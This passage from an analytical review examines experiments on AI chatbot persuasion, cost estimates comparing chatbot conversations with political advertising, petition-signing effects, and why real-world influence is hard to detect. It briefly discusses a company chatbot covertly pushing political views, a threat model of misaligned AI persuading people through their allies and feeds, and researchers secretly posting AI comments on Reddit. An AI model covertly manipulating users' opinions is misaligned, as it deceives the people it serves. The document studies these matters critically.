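The researchers first measured acceptance in two survey experiments. In one, 5,198 people either talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for it, or watched an unrelated video. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved people by 0.36 points and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The other experiment compared a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements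 on three issues. The advertisements moved people 0.06 points more on the five-point scale, but the researchers detected no difference in the share of people who supported each policy.

Dialogue therefore had no advantage over video, even when everyone was paying attention. The chatbot typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation, so it had little room to present facts. In the 2025 study of real elections by Lin and colleagues, conversations had a median length of about six minutes and moved voters more than political advertisements typically do. Chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards her, and those arguing for Trump moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards him.

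Chen and colleagues then estimated the cost of reaching people. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited users to chat with an AI, at first without payment and then for a $1 reward. They also calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific.

| Method | Cost per exposure | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |
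| AI conversation, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 percentage points | $74 |
| AI conversation, Meta users offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 percentage points | $53 |
| AI conversation, Prolific users | $2.39 | 5 percentage points | $48 |

The last column is the cost of an exposure divided by its effect, and the arithmetic is correct. A "persuaded voter" here is one additional supporter of the tuition policy, who is easier to win than an additional voter for a candidate.

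The chatbot's apparent price advantage depends on unequal assumptions. In the surveys, both formats had a lasting effect of about 5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect would survive outside a survey. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%. They assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect. If *d* is the share of the survey effect that an advertisement keeps, its cost per persuaded voter is

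$$\frac{\$0.05}{0.05 \times d} = \frac{\$1}{d}$$

At 1%, this gives the researchers' figure of $100, but at 14% it gives only about $7. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot would raise its cost to about $340 to $530. The researchers also used the high advertising price that campaign staff reported from the 2024 election, $50 per thousand viewings. Google's own data suggested $2.70 to $8.10, which would make advertisements even cheaper.

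A chatbot probably keeps more of its survey effect in ordinary use than an advertisement does, since someone who types replies must be paying some attention. But at these prices, it would have to keep a share 48 to 74 times as large to match advertising on cost. If advertisements keep more than about 2% of their effect, the chatbot would have to keep more than 100%, which is possible only if conversations work better outside surveys than in them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may favor the chatbot and that Prolific users engaged with it more willingly than Meta users did. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that AI conversations are cheaper than advertising.

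The paid Meta advertisement reached 8,253 people, but only 73 of them (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million such conversations and persuade about 57,000 people. These estimates may be too high, because a university ran the advertisements and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other sponsors.

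### From changed opinions to action

A campaign that gets people to talk still needs them to act afterwards. In their experiments on political action, Hackenburg and colleagues invited British adults to sign a real petition for one of eight causes, including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted only people who opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, and accepted updates from the organization behind the petition. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average, and the control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject.

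Persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Other actions changed less. In the first experiment, participants gave the organization an extra 8 pence on average from a bonus payment. They also clicked 2.3 more times in a dull task that raised money for it, but this effect was not statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

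The conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing was only 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Telling the model to provide facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures combined all the others and raised signing by 23.7 points.

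These correlations are weak evidence that attitudes and actions are unrelated, because with only eight strategies the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The results by prior support are more informative. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who had. Someone who already favours nuclear disarmament can't become much more favourable, but may never have come across the petition. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a campaign could gain from talking to its own supporters, who are presumably also more likely to answer its texts.

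*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed how much people gave to charity when real money was at stake. The experiment had 572 participants, some of whom acted as advisers. The others decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. They discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, with another person or with nobody. With about 140 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

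Talking a decision over with an AI doesn't seem to change behaviour much unless the AI has been told to change it. In the book experiment, a neutral chatbot had little influence on what people chose, but one told to promote certain titles had more. When Hackenburg and colleagues told an AI to raise money for Save the Children, donations rose.

All the petition signers were taking part in a paid survey, so these experiments can't show how many people would sign if a chatbot approached them on an ordinary day. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to using AI this way may be getting people to engage with it, since all eight of their strategies worked once people did.

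### Would a real-world effect be visible?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasion seen in experiments has not translated into influence outside them. Every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so if the models were superhuman persuaders, we should see the effects. He says there is no evidence of this. Simon also doubts that AI's persuasive ability will make as much difference as some people claim. He thinks changing a view someone already holds is even harder than getting their attention.

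The midterms are consistent with this but are a poor test of it. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that researchers identified close to 300 AI-generated ads, mostly from Republican sponsors, and that more than $187 million was spent promoting them. The Democrats won in a landslide, and the winners included two candidates such ads had attacked. But there was no control group, so nobody can tell whether the Democrats would have won by more without the ads. The ads were also static messages, so their apparent failure is weak evidence about dialogue.

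Three China-linked influence campaigns on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles, according to the network analysis firm Graphika. AI makes posts easy to produce, but these campaigns had a more basic problem, which was a lack of readers.

Even if dialogue worked as well in the midterms as in experiments, the election results might not show it. If each of Vector's 35,000 conversations raised the chance of a vote for its candidate by 5 percentage points, that would add 1,750 votes, spread over every race the firm worked on, and no analyst could detect them. The lack of a visible effect is therefore good evidence that AI has not yet persuaded voters on a large scale, but weak evidence about how persuasive a chatbot is when somebody does talk to it.

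Experiments in natural settings could find smaller effects, but they are difficult to run ethically. People can't agree in advance to covert persuasion without learning what to look for. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics in those comments and describes the project as a discontinued field experiment.

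Another reply to the sceptics is that campaigns have only just begun to use the technology. Katie Harbath, a political consultant who used to work at Facebook, told CBS News that they are "still very much in the experimental stage". Reply rates are low, and may rise as campaigns learn whom to text and what to send, or fall further as voters tire of these messages, as they have of other unsolicited texts.

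People also increasingly go to chatbots by choice. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and they expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax has already given it their attention, so the company that runs it doesn't have to pay for an advertisement to reach them. The cost estimates for campaigns therefore don't apply to that company.

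Kalla's experiment tests this possibility more directly than the text campaigns do, and it found little effect over eight weeks. But it covered only one policy, and the chatbot waited for users to bring it up. A company with a political aim could have its chatbot argue about every policy that users mention, or raise the subject itself, although users might then notice and leave. A small average effect could matter if enough people used the chatbot. If 50 million voters did, and the covert effect of one percentage point was real, 500,000 of them would change their answer.

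*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* goes further, arguing that a powerful AI could also target a person's allies and social media, so that "you may not be able to avoid AI even if you tried". Exposure would then no longer limit the AI's influence. This is a prediction about future systems, and the experiments with current chatbots neither support it nor rule it out.

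People look at their feeds every day, which they don't do with campaign chatbots, but few of the posts they see are meant to change anyone's mind. Kalla's chatbot was meant to persuade, but it may have had few chances to do so. Its effect of 0.034 SD is close to the effects of changing Facebook's ranking, most of which were within 0.03 SD of zero, and smaller than the 0.12 SD effect of switching on X's algorithm. The comparison is rough because these studies measured different attitudes over different periods, but it gives no sign that a covertly persuasive chatbot has more influence in ordinary use than a feed does.
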